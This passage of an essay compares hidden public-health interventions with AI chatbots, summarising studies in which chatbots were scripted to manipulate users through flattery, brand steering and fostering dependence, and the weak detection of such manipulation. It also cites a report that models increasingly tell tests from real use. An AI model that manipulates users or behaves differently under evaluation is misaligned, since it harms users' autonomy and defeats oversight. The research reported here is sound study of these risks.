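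Statewide bans slow this kind of learning in one respect, because a town in Utah can no longer try fluoride again unless the legislature changes the law. Laws that require every town to fluoridate have the same fault. But researchers can now compare Utah with its neighbours. In October 2026 the oldest children born since Utah's ban are only 17 months old, so dental surveys cannot yet show how it affected their teeth. If researchers examine seven-year-olds, as they did in Calgary, they will have an answer in about 2032.

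### Whether people notice influence by AI

People can have a laboratory test their tap water, but they usually have to judge a chatbot conversation for themselves. Recent experiments suggest that they rarely notice when the chatbot is steering them.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI system. They scripted manipulative tactics into the conversations, such as flattery, favouring a brand, or slipping in something the user had not asked for. A control group had no help. The other four groups used separate monitoring software, represented by an animated dog. Two groups learned about the tactics in advance, and the other two received warnings during the conversation. Within each pair, one group also had to respond to the software's prompts.

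Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. In the control group, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Only simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced that rate significantly, to 53.7%. Flattery was especially effective. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and went along with it 77% of the time.

People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow the manipulative recommendations (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to report being aware of the manipulation (−0.33). These associations are modest, accounting for about 5% and 11% of the variation between people, and the researchers treated them as exploratory. They don't show that trust caused anything, since people who pay little attention might both trust AI and fail to notice manipulation. But if the pattern holds up, users who are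 more influenced by a system will also be less likely to report that influence.

People who notice an intervention may still be swayed by it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. In their own study, however, warnings changed what people did without increasing the awareness they reported. Such warnings could protect individual users but still leave a regulator with no complaints to investigate.

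Software could do the reporting instead, but it would have to detect the right thing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk with a chatbot about everyday questions on topics such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it, and in others a hidden helpful one. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

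The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models predicting the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. A regulator who counted manipulative phrases might therefore pursue a chatbot that barely changes beliefs and clear one that changes them substantially. Measuring people's beliefs would be more reliable, just as a dental survey can reveal more than a reading of the fluoride level.

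Testing systems before their release will not fully solve the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so experts may miss dangerous behaviour that appears later. Experts also have to know what a system is for, because a chatbot designed to make people less hostile might pass every test for harmful advice while teaching users to ignore genuine grievances.

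### When the intervention changes the judge

Lead can damage a child's intelligence, but parents, engineers and journalists could still find it in Washington's water because the lead had not noticeably impaired their judgement. An intervention that changes adults' trust or willingness to object might affect the people who would have to discover its faults.

Suppose, in the earlier model, that a drug makes people so trusting that the public's yearly chance of finding a fault falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If the experts' chance stays at 0.1, the average fault then lasts 7.9 years instead of 2.7. If the experts also take the drug and their chance falls to 0.01, the average rises to about 25 years. The worst fault would be too high a dose, because people would become less likely to object as the problem grew.

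Hidden interventions might also make mistakes easier to find. A drug that made people braver or more honest could produce more whistle-blowers, and an administrator with a stronger conscience might refuse to hide a bad result. Ordinary education changes people's judgement too, and often makes them better critics of their teachers. So the objection to affecting people's judgement depends on whether the intervention leaves them better or worse at finding its faults, which nobody can infer from the intervener's good intentions.

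A calmer feed raises a milder version of the problem. Angry posts are often unpleasant and unfair, but they can also contain information. A Flint resident's post saying that officials were lying and poisoning children might have shown several of the signs that Piccardi and colleagues' system screens for, including social distrust. If a platform demoted such posts, other residents might take longer to learn that their neighbours' water was brown too, and the platform could count the drop in anger as a success.

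To guard against this, an intervener could decide in advance what result would make it stop, and let outsiders measure that result. It could also keep some people out of the programme so that their judgement is unaffected, as a platform could easily do with some of its users. Crutchfield's plan rules out such a group because the drug is meant to reach everyone.
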